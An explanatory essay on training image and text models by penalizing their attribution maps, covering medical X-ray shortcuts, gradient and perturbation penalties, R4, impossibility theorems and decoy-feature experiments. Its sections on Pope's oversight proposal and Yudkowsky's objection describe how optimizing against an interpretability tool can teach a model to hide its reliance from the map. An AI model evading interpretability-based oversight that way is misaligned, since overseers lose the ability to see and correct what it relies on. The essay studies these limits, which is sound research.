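# Overseeing a model's training through its attribution maps

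## What attribution maps are, and the proposal to correct training through them

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of a model's input by how much the output supposedly depends on it. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches, and the map is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. For a language model, they are words or pieces of words. Researchers first used these maps to inspect models that had finished training. A smaller line of work uses them as a training signal. A person marks what the map should highlight, and training adjusts the model to bring its map closer to the marking, in the hope that its decisions will change accordingly.

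The case study *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, for example, describes a team that trained an image network to sort chest X-rays into healthy lungs, ordinary viral pneumonia and Covid-19. The network classified 91% of held-out images correctly and identified 96% of the Covid cases. But when the team drew an attribution map for a Covid patient, it highlighted the letter "R" near the top of the image, which only marks the patient's right side. The team guessed that hospitals in a region hit hard by Covid might have had machines that add the letter automatically, or that staff might have found it easier to place because Covid patients often lie face down. A doctor who sees that map wants to tell the network to stop using the letter. Ordinary training gives her no way to do this, because she can supply only images and diagnoses, and the diagnoses were already correct.

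*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a mark that identifies an image's source can help a model predict its label. The study pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A pneumonia network trained on the pooled images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A separate network, trained only to name the hospital, was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heat maps highlighted a metal tag that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

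That last map comes from the hospital-naming network, so it shows only that a network could use the tag. Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* has maps from networks that diagnose disease. These maps put positive scores on side markers and on the printed word PORTABLE, which appears when a patient is too ill to leave bed. In one of them, the network scored a suspicious patch of lung as evidence against pneumonia, but still ranked the patient fairly high for pneumonia because of the edges of the image.

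A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The usual way to catch one is to measure out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as X-rays from a hospital where the tag carries no information. Zech and colleagues ran a controlled test with sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With nearly all the pneumonia at Mount Sinai, the shortcut raised the first score to 0.899 and lowered the second to 0.641.

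*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) warns that a model can pass even this external test by relying on medically irrelevant cues, because some of them carry over to new hospitals. The PORTABLE label is probably one of these, since doctors everywhere order bedside X-rays for their sickest patients.

### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is nowhere near linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function can play the role of the weights:

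$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on input $x$, and $x_i$ is one input value. A large $g_i$, positive or negative, means that a tiny change to that value would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes every $g_i$, so the method is fast enough to run throughout training.

Input gradients are limited because they measure only the effect of tiny changes to the input. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that they can be uninformatively small for inputs far from the decision boundary. A network that is already certain of "Covid" because of the letter could therefore have a faint gradient on the letter.

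Three other methods will come up repeatedly. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), runs the same backward pass but discards negative gradients at each rectifier (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input). As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes, this means it cannot show evidence against a class. Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to the channels of a late layer instead of the pixels. It averages each channel's gradients into one weight, adds up the channels using those weights and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Integrated gradients averages the gradient for each input value along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the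 value in the real input and in the baseline.

These methods can disagree without either being wrong, so anyone who corrects an attribution map is correcting the output of one particular method. For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input $(4, 1)$, the input gradient is $(2, 3)$, which ranks $x_2$ higher. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(8, 3)$, which ranks $x_1$ higher. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in each input, while integrated gradients divides the output's total change from its baseline value among the inputs.

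All four are post-hoc maps, which a program computes to describe a prediction that the model made without using them. The alternative is a mediating map, which the model computes internally and uses in its later layers.

### Pleasing the doctor and describing the model

To correct a map, someone has to specify what it should look like. An annotation mask, made by a human or a program, marks which parts of an input should or should not matter. Ross and colleagues' mask is a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever an input value should be irrelevant. The Covid team instead marked the regions the model was allowed to use. They hired crowdworkers to outline the torso, lungs and throat on nearly 3,000 X-rays, then retrained the model with a map penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the map departs from the mask. These methods are called explanation-guided learning or, in some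 of the literature, explanatory interactive learning.

The retrained network was 94.5% accurate and its maps showed patterns in the lungs. It looked like a success. Then the team went through the maps with four physicians, who wondered why some of them highlighted the area around the shoulders. The bones there were still growing. Every healthy image and every viral pneumonia image in the database came from a child, while the Covid patients were mostly adults, so the network could get a long way by telling children from grown-ups. The team replaced the children's X-rays with images from another source, and accuracy fell to 67%. (That last model trained without the masks, so the comparison isn't clean.)

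A map can fail on plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a human thinks should matter, or separately on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model's output really depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation, which may be worse than no explanation.

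Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system to show how easily a map's usefulness can mislead. Its heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better with this map than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. But the map contains no information about how the model decides. They conclude that people cannot judge whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the map.

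This matters more when the map is used in training, because a penalty on the map directly rewards plausibility. The loss trains the map to match the mask, so a match afterwards isn't evidence that the model's decision process has changed.

Better evidence comes from changing the input and watching the output. DeGrave and colleagues found that their Covid networks' maps highlighted side markers, so they swapped the markers between a Covid image and a non-Covid image. The predicted odds of Covid rose with the marker that was more common in Covid images and fell with the other one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. The maps were therefore right about the markers, though not necessarily about everything else. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range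 of inputs.

### Pope's proposal

Ross (2018) complains in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that explanation tools on their own "cannot correct the problems they reveal". In an earlier paper, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had already stated that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge.

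The proposal depends on the map being faithful to the model at the end of training, after many steps that optimize the map itself. A map that is faithful to the starting model does not guarantee this.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope turned the idea into a proposal for overseeing AI systems in week 3 of *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup* (2022), a review of papers that use interpretability to guide training. He was commenting on saliency-guided Q-networks, a method that trains game-playing and control agents to rely on the pixels their own saliency maps highlight. He hoped that if such models really depend on their saliency maps, "we can supervise the training process by intervening on the saliency maps".

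Pope expected many of his colleagues to find input maps too crude for the job. Most proposals for steering training through interpretability assume tools that can trace a model's internal computations step by step. He answered that input maps already existed and took little enough compute to supervise a whole training run, while the better tools of 2022 took too much. Researchers could run real experiments with the maps and learn practical things, such as how to measure what an intervention changed and how to help people use oversight tools at scale.

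He also expected the better tools to be imperfect, so learning to shape a model with a flawed and exploitable tool would be useful practice. This second argument is the stronger one because it holds even if saliency maps prove not to be useful. It also applies to current work. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes to guide training by understanding what a model is learning, an approach it calls *intentional design*.

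The post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* grants that feeding an interpretability tool into the training loss has a deservedly bad reputation. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of this well-known objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In the X-ray case, training can lower a map penalty either by making the network stop depending on the letter or by keeping the dependence in a form the map doesn't register, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

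Pope saw this problem and suggested a way to measure it. His procedure is to mark every feature that could possibly solve a task, then train with a penalty on all the marked features, raising the penalty until the map shows almost no reliance on any of them. If the map were perfect, accuracy should collapse, because the model would have no useful features left. Any accuracy that remains comes from reliance the map missed. He proposed this as a way to rank saliency methods and gave no results.

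### What an edit to a map can change

"Intervening on the map" could mean changing only the picture, changing the training loss so that the model learns different weights, or changing a quantity the model computes with, which can change the output immediately. A two-input model is enough to show the differences.

Let $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is a real sign of disease and $x_2$ is the hospital tag. The input gradient is $(2, 3)$ at every input, and at $x = (1, 1)$ the output is 5. If the doctor changes the heat map from $(2, 3)$ to $(2, 0)$, the output is still 5, because the map only describes the model and is not used to compute the output.

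Now suppose the loss uses her $(2, 0)$ as a target, and training reduces the weight of 3 to zero, so the model becomes $f = 2x_1$. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 used to take the output from 5 to 8, but now the output stays at 2. The tag no longer affects the output for any patient, including those nobody annotated, because a linear model has the same gradient at every input. A deep network's gradient varies from input to input, so a zero gradient for the tag on the training images is weaker evidence that the network ignores the tag on other images.

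Even in the linear case, a model penalized for using one input can get the same information from another. Suppose a third input $x_3$, say the brightness of the image border, equals $x_2$ throughout the training data. Then $f = 2x_1 + 3x_3$ satisfies a penalty on the $x_2$ entry alone. This model gives the same answers on all the training data and its map is zero where the doctor asked for zero, but its diagnosis still depends on the hospital. Real X-rays also carry information about the hospital in many places. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 patches, an average of 35.7 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so a mask over the metal tag would leave most of those patches untouched.

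For the third kind of edit, the map has to be part of the model. Let $f = 2m_1x_1 + 3m_2x_2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are gates that the model sets between 0 and 1. The map is $(m_1, m_2)$. At $x = (1, 1)$ with both gates open, the output is 5. Setting $m_2$ to 0 lowers the output to 2 without retraining. But the weight of 3 remains, so if the model opens that gate for the next patient, the tag will affect the output again.

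A map has causal relevance if intervening on it changes the model's decisions as intended. In training, a penalty on $x_2$ should yield a model whose output does not change when $x_2$ changes. At run time, overwriting the map's entry for $x_2$ should remove the contribution of $x_2$ to the current output. A map can have one kind of causal relevance without the other. The plain gradient map of the linear model has it in training but not at run time.

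Causal relevance is also different from faithfulness. Both gates are 1, which suggests that the two inputs matter equally, but one contributes 2 and the other 3. The map can switch inputs on and off, but it is a poor measure of how much each one matters. It can also fail as a switch if the model has a path that bypasses the gate. If the function is instead $f = 2m_1x_1 + 3m_2x_2 + x_2$, the output at $(1, 1)$ is 6 with both gates open. Closing the second gate lowers the output to 3, but the tag still contributes 1 of that 3 even though its value in the map is zero.

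## What a penalty on the map constrains: theory and its tests

Most explanation-guided learning does without gates. It trains an ordinary network with a penalty on its post-hoc maps, and many later versions build on the loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

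Here $n$ indexes training examples, $d$ input values and $k$ classes. The network gives class $k$ the probability $\hat y_{nk}$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The annotation mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where an input value should not matter.

The first term is the usual label loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The middle term, the map penalty, sums the squared input gradients of the masked values. The last term, weight decay, penalises the square of every parameter $\theta_i$, which favours small weights and therefore smoother functions. Weight decay matters a great deal here.

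Ross and colleagues penalize the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over classes, because that version worked best in practice. It also helps when a network is so confident that the gradients of its probabilities are small. Suppose a two-class network is 99% sure, and its log odds rise by 1 for each unit of a masked feature. The probability changes by only about 0.01 per unit, but the summed log probabilities change by 0.98. But when the network is exactly 50% sure, the gradients for the two classes cancel and the penalty is zero, however strongly the log odds depend on the feature.

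The loss has no term for features that should matter. Ross and colleagues left one out because the gradients for those features should often be small, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training needs a second derivative, with respect to one input and one parameter. For example, a single unit that outputs $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, with $w_1$ and $x$ positive, has slope $w_1w_2$. The penalty is therefore $(w_1w_2)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1w_2^2$. In a full network, software computes these quantities by backpropagating through the first backward pass.

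Choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, fails here because a network that uses the shortcut may well score best on held-out data from the same source. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the label loss are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, however, the label loss becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing.

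### Flat at every training point

No choice of $\lambda_1$ helps if the penalty is already zero. Here is an invented function, taken from none of the papers, in which that happens:

$$f = x_1 + 3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3$$

As before, $x_1$ is a real sign of disease and $x_2$ is the hospital tag, now equal to 0 when absent and 1 when present. The tag contributes $3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3$ to the output, so the gradient for $x_2$ is $6x_2(1-x_2)$, which is zero at both values. A penalty on this gradient is therefore zero on every training image, however heavily it is weighted. But adding the tag to an image still raises the output by $3 - 2 = 1$. The increase happens between the two values, where the gradient peaks at 1.5 when $x_2 = 0.5$, and no training image has a value in that range.

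Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, would report this dependence:

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 6a(1-a)\,da = 1$$

Two rectifiers can produce this behaviour without a contrived polynomial. The function $f = x_1 + \max(0, 2x_2 - 0.5) - \max(0, 2x_2 - 1.5)$ is flat in $x_2$ near 0 and near 1, and climbs by 1 in between. If the tag predicts the label, this ramp lowers the label loss without raising the map penalty. Only weight decay discourages it, because a ramp that is flat at both ends needs larger weights than a gentle straight line. Real tags vary in brightness and position, so a penalty on real images would sample more of the slope than this one does, though how much more has to be measured.

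Annotating more images would not solve the problem. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out when a constraint that holds on annotated examples also holds on new ones. Let $\phi$ be a loss that is zero wherever a model's map obeys the constraint. If the map obeys it on $k$ random examples, then with probability at least $1-p$ the average of $\phi$ over the whole distribution is at most

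$$2R_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/p)}{2k}}$$

where $R_k$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the losses of the available models can match random noise. With $p = 0.05$, the square root is 0.21 for 50 annotated examples and 0.047 for 1,000. $R_k$ can be very large for a flexible class of models, so the total bound may still be useless.

Pukdee and colleagues also show how such constraints reduce the number of labelled examples needed to choose a good model: ruling out models with the wrong gradients leaves a smaller set to choose from. For linear models with a thousand inputs spread evenly over a sphere, requiring the gradient to point within 6 degrees of a reference direction lowers their complexity bound about tenfold. If the constraint is wrong, it may rule out the good models too.

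These guarantees apply to new data from the same distribution. The cubic meets its constraint on such data because its gradient for the tag is zero whether or not an image has a tag. But its diagnosis still changes when the tag moves to a different kind of patient.

### Perturbing the features instead

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, turned this gap between local and global behaviour into a theorem. They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can be conditioned exactly on observations. The inputs are two-dimensional, with the shortcut in $x_2$, and the similarity between two inputs is

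$$k(x,\tilde x) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big)$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far you have to move along input $i$ before the function can change much. Heo and colleagues put a Gamma prior on $\theta_i^{-2}$ with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means long length scales and smooth functions.

This setting allows a perfect version of the map penalty: they simply condition on the slope in $x_2$ being zero at every training point. Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound on how much the output still changes when the shortcut moves by $\delta$:

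$$f(x + [0,\delta]) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

The factor in front matters most. To make the change small, $\alpha/\beta$ has to be small, which means smoothing the whole function heavily. With a Gaussian process you could smooth $x_2$ alone. Heo and colleagues argue that a deep network in practice allows only overall smoothing, through tools like weight decay, and that this also weakens the response to features that should matter.

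The rest of the formula is less reliable. The proof uses an approximation that holds only when $x_2$ is much further than $\delta$ from every training value. The bound also can't be true for all data, because if every label were zero, the fitted function would be zero everywhere and the output would not change. I read the bound as saying that a zero gradient at the training points still allows the output to change, and that smoothing controls how much, which is also what the cubic shows.

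Neural networks behave similarly. For a two-layer rectifier network whose masked gradients are exactly zero on the training data, Heo and colleagues find that the output can still change in proportion to the distance moved and the squared size of the weights. They also trained a small network with a gradient penalty on two-dimensional data. Without weight decay, the decision boundary ran parallel to the shortcut axis at every training point and curved everywhere else, but strong weight decay straightened it.

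Their alternative is to change the masked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \gamma \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot A_n),\, y_n\big)\Big\}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so only masked values move, each by at most $\kappa$. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too hard, so they tried three substitutes. The first averages the loss over random noise. The second, projected gradient descent, takes seven steps towards a perturbation that raises the loss. The third, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network to get a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. Those ranges become too loose in large networks.

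Theorem 2 gives this kind of training an upper bound:

$$|f(x+[0,\delta]) - f(x)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{max}f_{max}$$

Here $\delta_{max}$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from the training data, and $f_{max}$ is the largest output. The new quantity is the coverage gap $C$, the largest distance along the shortcut axis from any input to the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. Better perturbation training shrinks $C$, so the output can become stable without heavy smoothing.

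But the perturbations have to be big enough. In the cubic, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by only 0.028, so training with $\kappa = 0.1$ would barely reduce the dependence on the tag. Whoever designs the perturbations has to know that the relevant change is a whole tag. Ross and colleagues chose gradients partly to avoid having to design perturbations for each domain.

### When there are many copies of the shortcut

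Perturbation training has a weakness of its own, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate with a linear regression. There are $D$ masked features, each exactly equal to the target $y$, and one permitted feature equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds random noise of variance 1 to the masked features. Under Proposition 1, the fitted weights are

$$w_{masked} = \frac{1}{D+K} \text{ each}, \qquad w_{permitted} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

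With $K = 10$ and a single masked feature, the permitted feature keeps a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. With 90 masked features, it keeps only 0.1. Each masked feature then has a weight of just 0.01, but together they account for 0.9 of the prediction. The noise added to each masked feature is independent, so averaging all 90 mostly cancels it. A masked image region can easily contain hundreds of pixels that all reveal the label.

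Heo and colleagues use this result to motivate adding a gradient penalty to perturbation training. The linear case doesn't quite support that, because the two methods are the same there. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the masked inputs raises the expected squared error by exactly $\sigma^2\sum w_d^2$, and in a linear model $w_d$ is the input gradient. A gradient penalty of weight 1 would therefore fail in the same way. A weight of 1,000 would fix the problem, leaving the permitted feature with 0.99, but so would noise of variance 1,000. The methods differ only in nonlinear networks, where noise that large would obscure the image and a large gradient penalty might flatten the whole function.

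### What happened on four datasets

Heo and colleagues tested all of this on data with known shortcuts. In the decoy-digit task, each image shows a handwritten digit and a simple coloured image side by side, in random order, and the coloured image gives away the label. The plant task is to separate healthy from diseased leaves without using the background. In the skin-lesion task, half of the benign training images contain a colourful patch. The last dataset is a six-class subset of Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions.

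The first three columns below give accuracy, in percent, on the worst-performing group of images. The last gives relative core sensitivity, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise in the relevant region lowers the model's accuracy more than noise in the irrelevant region does.

| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
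| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Projected gradient descent + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

Heo and colleagues claim that the combined methods cut the previous best error rate by 20–90%. That range is about right, but the top of it comes from the synthetic data. Compared with the best earlier map penalty on each dataset, the combined methods cut worst-group error by 92% on decoy digits, 37% on plants and 17% on skin lesions.

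The decoy result also depended on tuning with data that a hospital with an unnoticed shortcut doesn't have. Heo and colleagues chose their settings on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the label. These settings affected the result considerably. With projected gradient descent held fixed, worst-group accuracy was 95.8% at a penalty weight of 1, 87.6% at 5 and 57.2% at 0.0001. In a separate sweep, the gradient penalty alone never got above 36.2%, well short of the 46.2% in the main results. For the main results, they also tuned weight decay, which might explain the difference.

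A low map penalty can simply mean that a network responds weakly to everything. Two networks trained on the decoy digits show this. The typical gradient over the decoy was 0.0023 in the network trained with the gradient penalty and 6.7 in the one trained with interval bounds, almost 3,000 times larger. Judged by the map penalty, the first network is far better, yet their worst-group accuracies were 46.2% and 47.6%. The gradient penalty had also flattened the response to the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 0.26 times as large as the digit's, compared with 0.05 times for interval bounds.

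Something similar seems to have happened with the skin lesions. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. That is a bad trade for a cancer detector, although the results varied a lot between runs.

The plant data are a cleaner test of the theory because Heo and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to the background. At the lowest strength, the gradient penalty alone and its combination with projected gradient descent had similar worst-group accuracies, 66.1% and 67.2%. At thirty times that strength, the accuracies were 34.8% and 50.8%. You would expect this pattern if a gradient penalty controls small changes better than large ones.

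None of the methods removed the shortcut completely. If a network did not rely on the patches in benign skin images, painting over them should hardly change its accuracy on those images. When Heo and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for projected gradient descent, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for interval bounds with a gradient penalty.

A map that reflects more of the model's dependence on a feature isn't automatically a better training signal. Integrated gradients would reflect the dependence in the cubic, but when Heo and colleagues penalized them on the decoy digits, worst-group accuracy was 17.6%, far below the 46.2% for plain gradients.

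On the skin-lesion data, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, and training with projected gradient descent and a gradient penalty took 7 times as long.

### Penalizing the steepest slope nearby

Two of the same researchers later went back to gradients with a stronger penalty. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize the largest masked gradient anywhere in a ball around each training example:

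$$\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le r}\big\|A_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n + A_n\odot\xi)\big\|$$

They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". In the cubic, the slope reaches 0.54 within a ball of radius 0.1 around $x_2 = 0$, and its peak of 1.5 within a ball of radius 0.5. The penalty is no longer zero, so it pushes training to flatten the ramp.

If the masked gradient never exceeds $s$ within radius $r$, then by the mean value theorem, changing the masked features within that radius can't move the output by more than $s \cdot r$. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $s \cdot r(1 + r/2)$, and their proof wrongly assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives. For example, the function $\sin(100x)/100$ has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative of up to 100. The mean value theorem argument doesn't need this assumption.

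The guarantee holds only inside the ball. With a radius of 0.1 around both tag values, the function can rise arbitrarily steeply between 0.1 and 0.9.

The largest gradient, like the worst perturbation, is too hard to find exactly, so there are again three approximations: random sampling, an adversarial search, and certified bounds from interval arithmetic. The formulas printed for the random and certified versions measure the gradient's change from its value at the training point, rather than its size. Taken literally, they would assign zero penalty to $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, which depends heavily on the tag but has the same gradient everywhere. The objective itself doesn't have this problem.

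Ghitu and colleagues ran experiments on six datasets. Three contain planted shortcuts: a grey patch in the corner of digit images, a coloured patch on skin images, and a word in film reviews ("spielberg" in the positive ones, "jonah" in the negative ones). The other three are the skin lesions, plants and Salient ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, except for Salient ImageNet, where it gives relative core sensitivity.

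| Dataset | Gradient penalty | Interval bounds + gradient penalty | R4, random | R4, adversarial | R4, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Decoy skin images | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Decoy film reviews | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Skin lesions | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
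| Salient ImageNet | 51.6 | – | 62.4 | 68.5 | – |

Some version of R4 scores highest in every row, though not always the same one, and Ghitu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 6 percentage points. Random sampling is best on skin lesions but nearly the worst on plants, where its standard deviation across runs was 29 points. The certified version has the best record, but interval bounds don't scale to large networks, and its accuracy on the decoy skin images dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers.

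Their most important finding may be in an appendix. For most methods, accuracy on the decoy digits hardly changed when they varied the share of training images that had masks and kept weight decay fixed, but it changed a lot when they varied the weight decay. They suggest that weight decay may account for much of the benefit that earlier papers credited to the masks, which fits Theorem 1 and raises the possibility that even random masks would help by smoothing the network. The exception was the certified version, which needed no weight decay on the decoy digits and whose accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks at all.

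Mask quality also mattered. Enlarging the masks until they covered relevant features did the most damage, while shrinking them did very little. Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize accuracy over quantity when collecting masks.

### What a map can tell you about behaviour

A doctor who has trained a network with any of these penalties will probably want to look at its maps and conclude that the tag no longer matters. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a popular class of maps this inference has no general justification. Their main result covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

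$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose you see only the map and must decide whether the output near this input is sensitive to the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing. For any map, there are models that share it but behave completely differently near the input, because the scores also depend on what the model does far away, near the baseline, and changes there can cancel out the effect of changes near the input.

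A second invented function shows that little can be inferred about one map from a zero in the other. Let $f = x_1 + 4x_2(1-x_2)$, with the tag present ($x_2 = 1$) and a baseline of 0. The output is the same at $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so integrated gradients gives the tag a score of zero. But the input gradient at $x_2 = 1$ is −4, and a half-faded tag would raise the output by 1. The cubic is the opposite case, with a gradient of zero and an integrated-gradients score of 1.

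People make this inference in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the scores behind SHAP) as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

These theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show that maps usually mislead. They also don't apply to linear models, where most methods get the answer right. The main result doesn't cover gradients either, but gradients are only reliable for tiny changes. Training with a map penalty might restrict the possible models enough to make the maps informative again, but that would have to be shown for the training method in question. Another reason for caution is that maps can change a great deal while a model's predictions stay nearly the same, as Ghitu and colleagues note.

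Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which behaviour you care about and then querying the model many times. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps were a small test of this kind. Such testing is slower than looking at a heat map and covers only the changes someone thinks to try.

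## Experiments in which the shortcut is known in advance

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, to choose a behaviour and test it directly, is easiest to follow when the shortcut is already known. Most experiments on explanation-guided learning start with a known shortcut. The researchers plant a feature that gives away the label in the training data, or find one already there, and make an annotation mask that covers it. They train one network with a map penalty and one without, then test both on data where the feature is missing, random or reversed. A network that still depends on the feature will lose accuracy, whatever its maps look like.

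### Grey squares and borrowed flowers

The best-known example comes from Ross and colleagues, who used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a 4×4 grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the brightness of the square was $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 always came with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

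A small network trained on ordinary digits got 96% of test images right. The same network trained on digits with the squares got 99.6% of its training images right, but only 55% of the test images. When Ross and colleagues masked the squares and penalized their gradients, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

The same penalty helped less when Heo and colleagues and Ghitu and colleagues tested it on their own decoy digits. However, both teams scored the worst-performing group of images, which gives lower figures than an average would, and Heo and colleagues used a whole second picture as the decoy instead of a small square.

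In another test, Ross and colleagues combined measurements of breast tumours with measurements of iris flowers. Each of the 100 examples had 30 numbers describing a tumour and 4 describing a flower, and the species of flower revealed the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits of the data, the network's accuracy averaged 92% with the flower numbers in the test set and 81% without them. A penalty on the flower numbers made its accuracy almost identical with and without them.

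They also built a dataset that a network could classify correctly with either of two rules. The images were 5×5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners matched and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. When they penalized reliance on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule, and at intermediate penalty settings it used both. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images.

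Masks also reduced the amount of data needed. When they penalized everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Penalizing the corners instead had the opposite effect on small datasets. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because four corners can match in 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24 ways.

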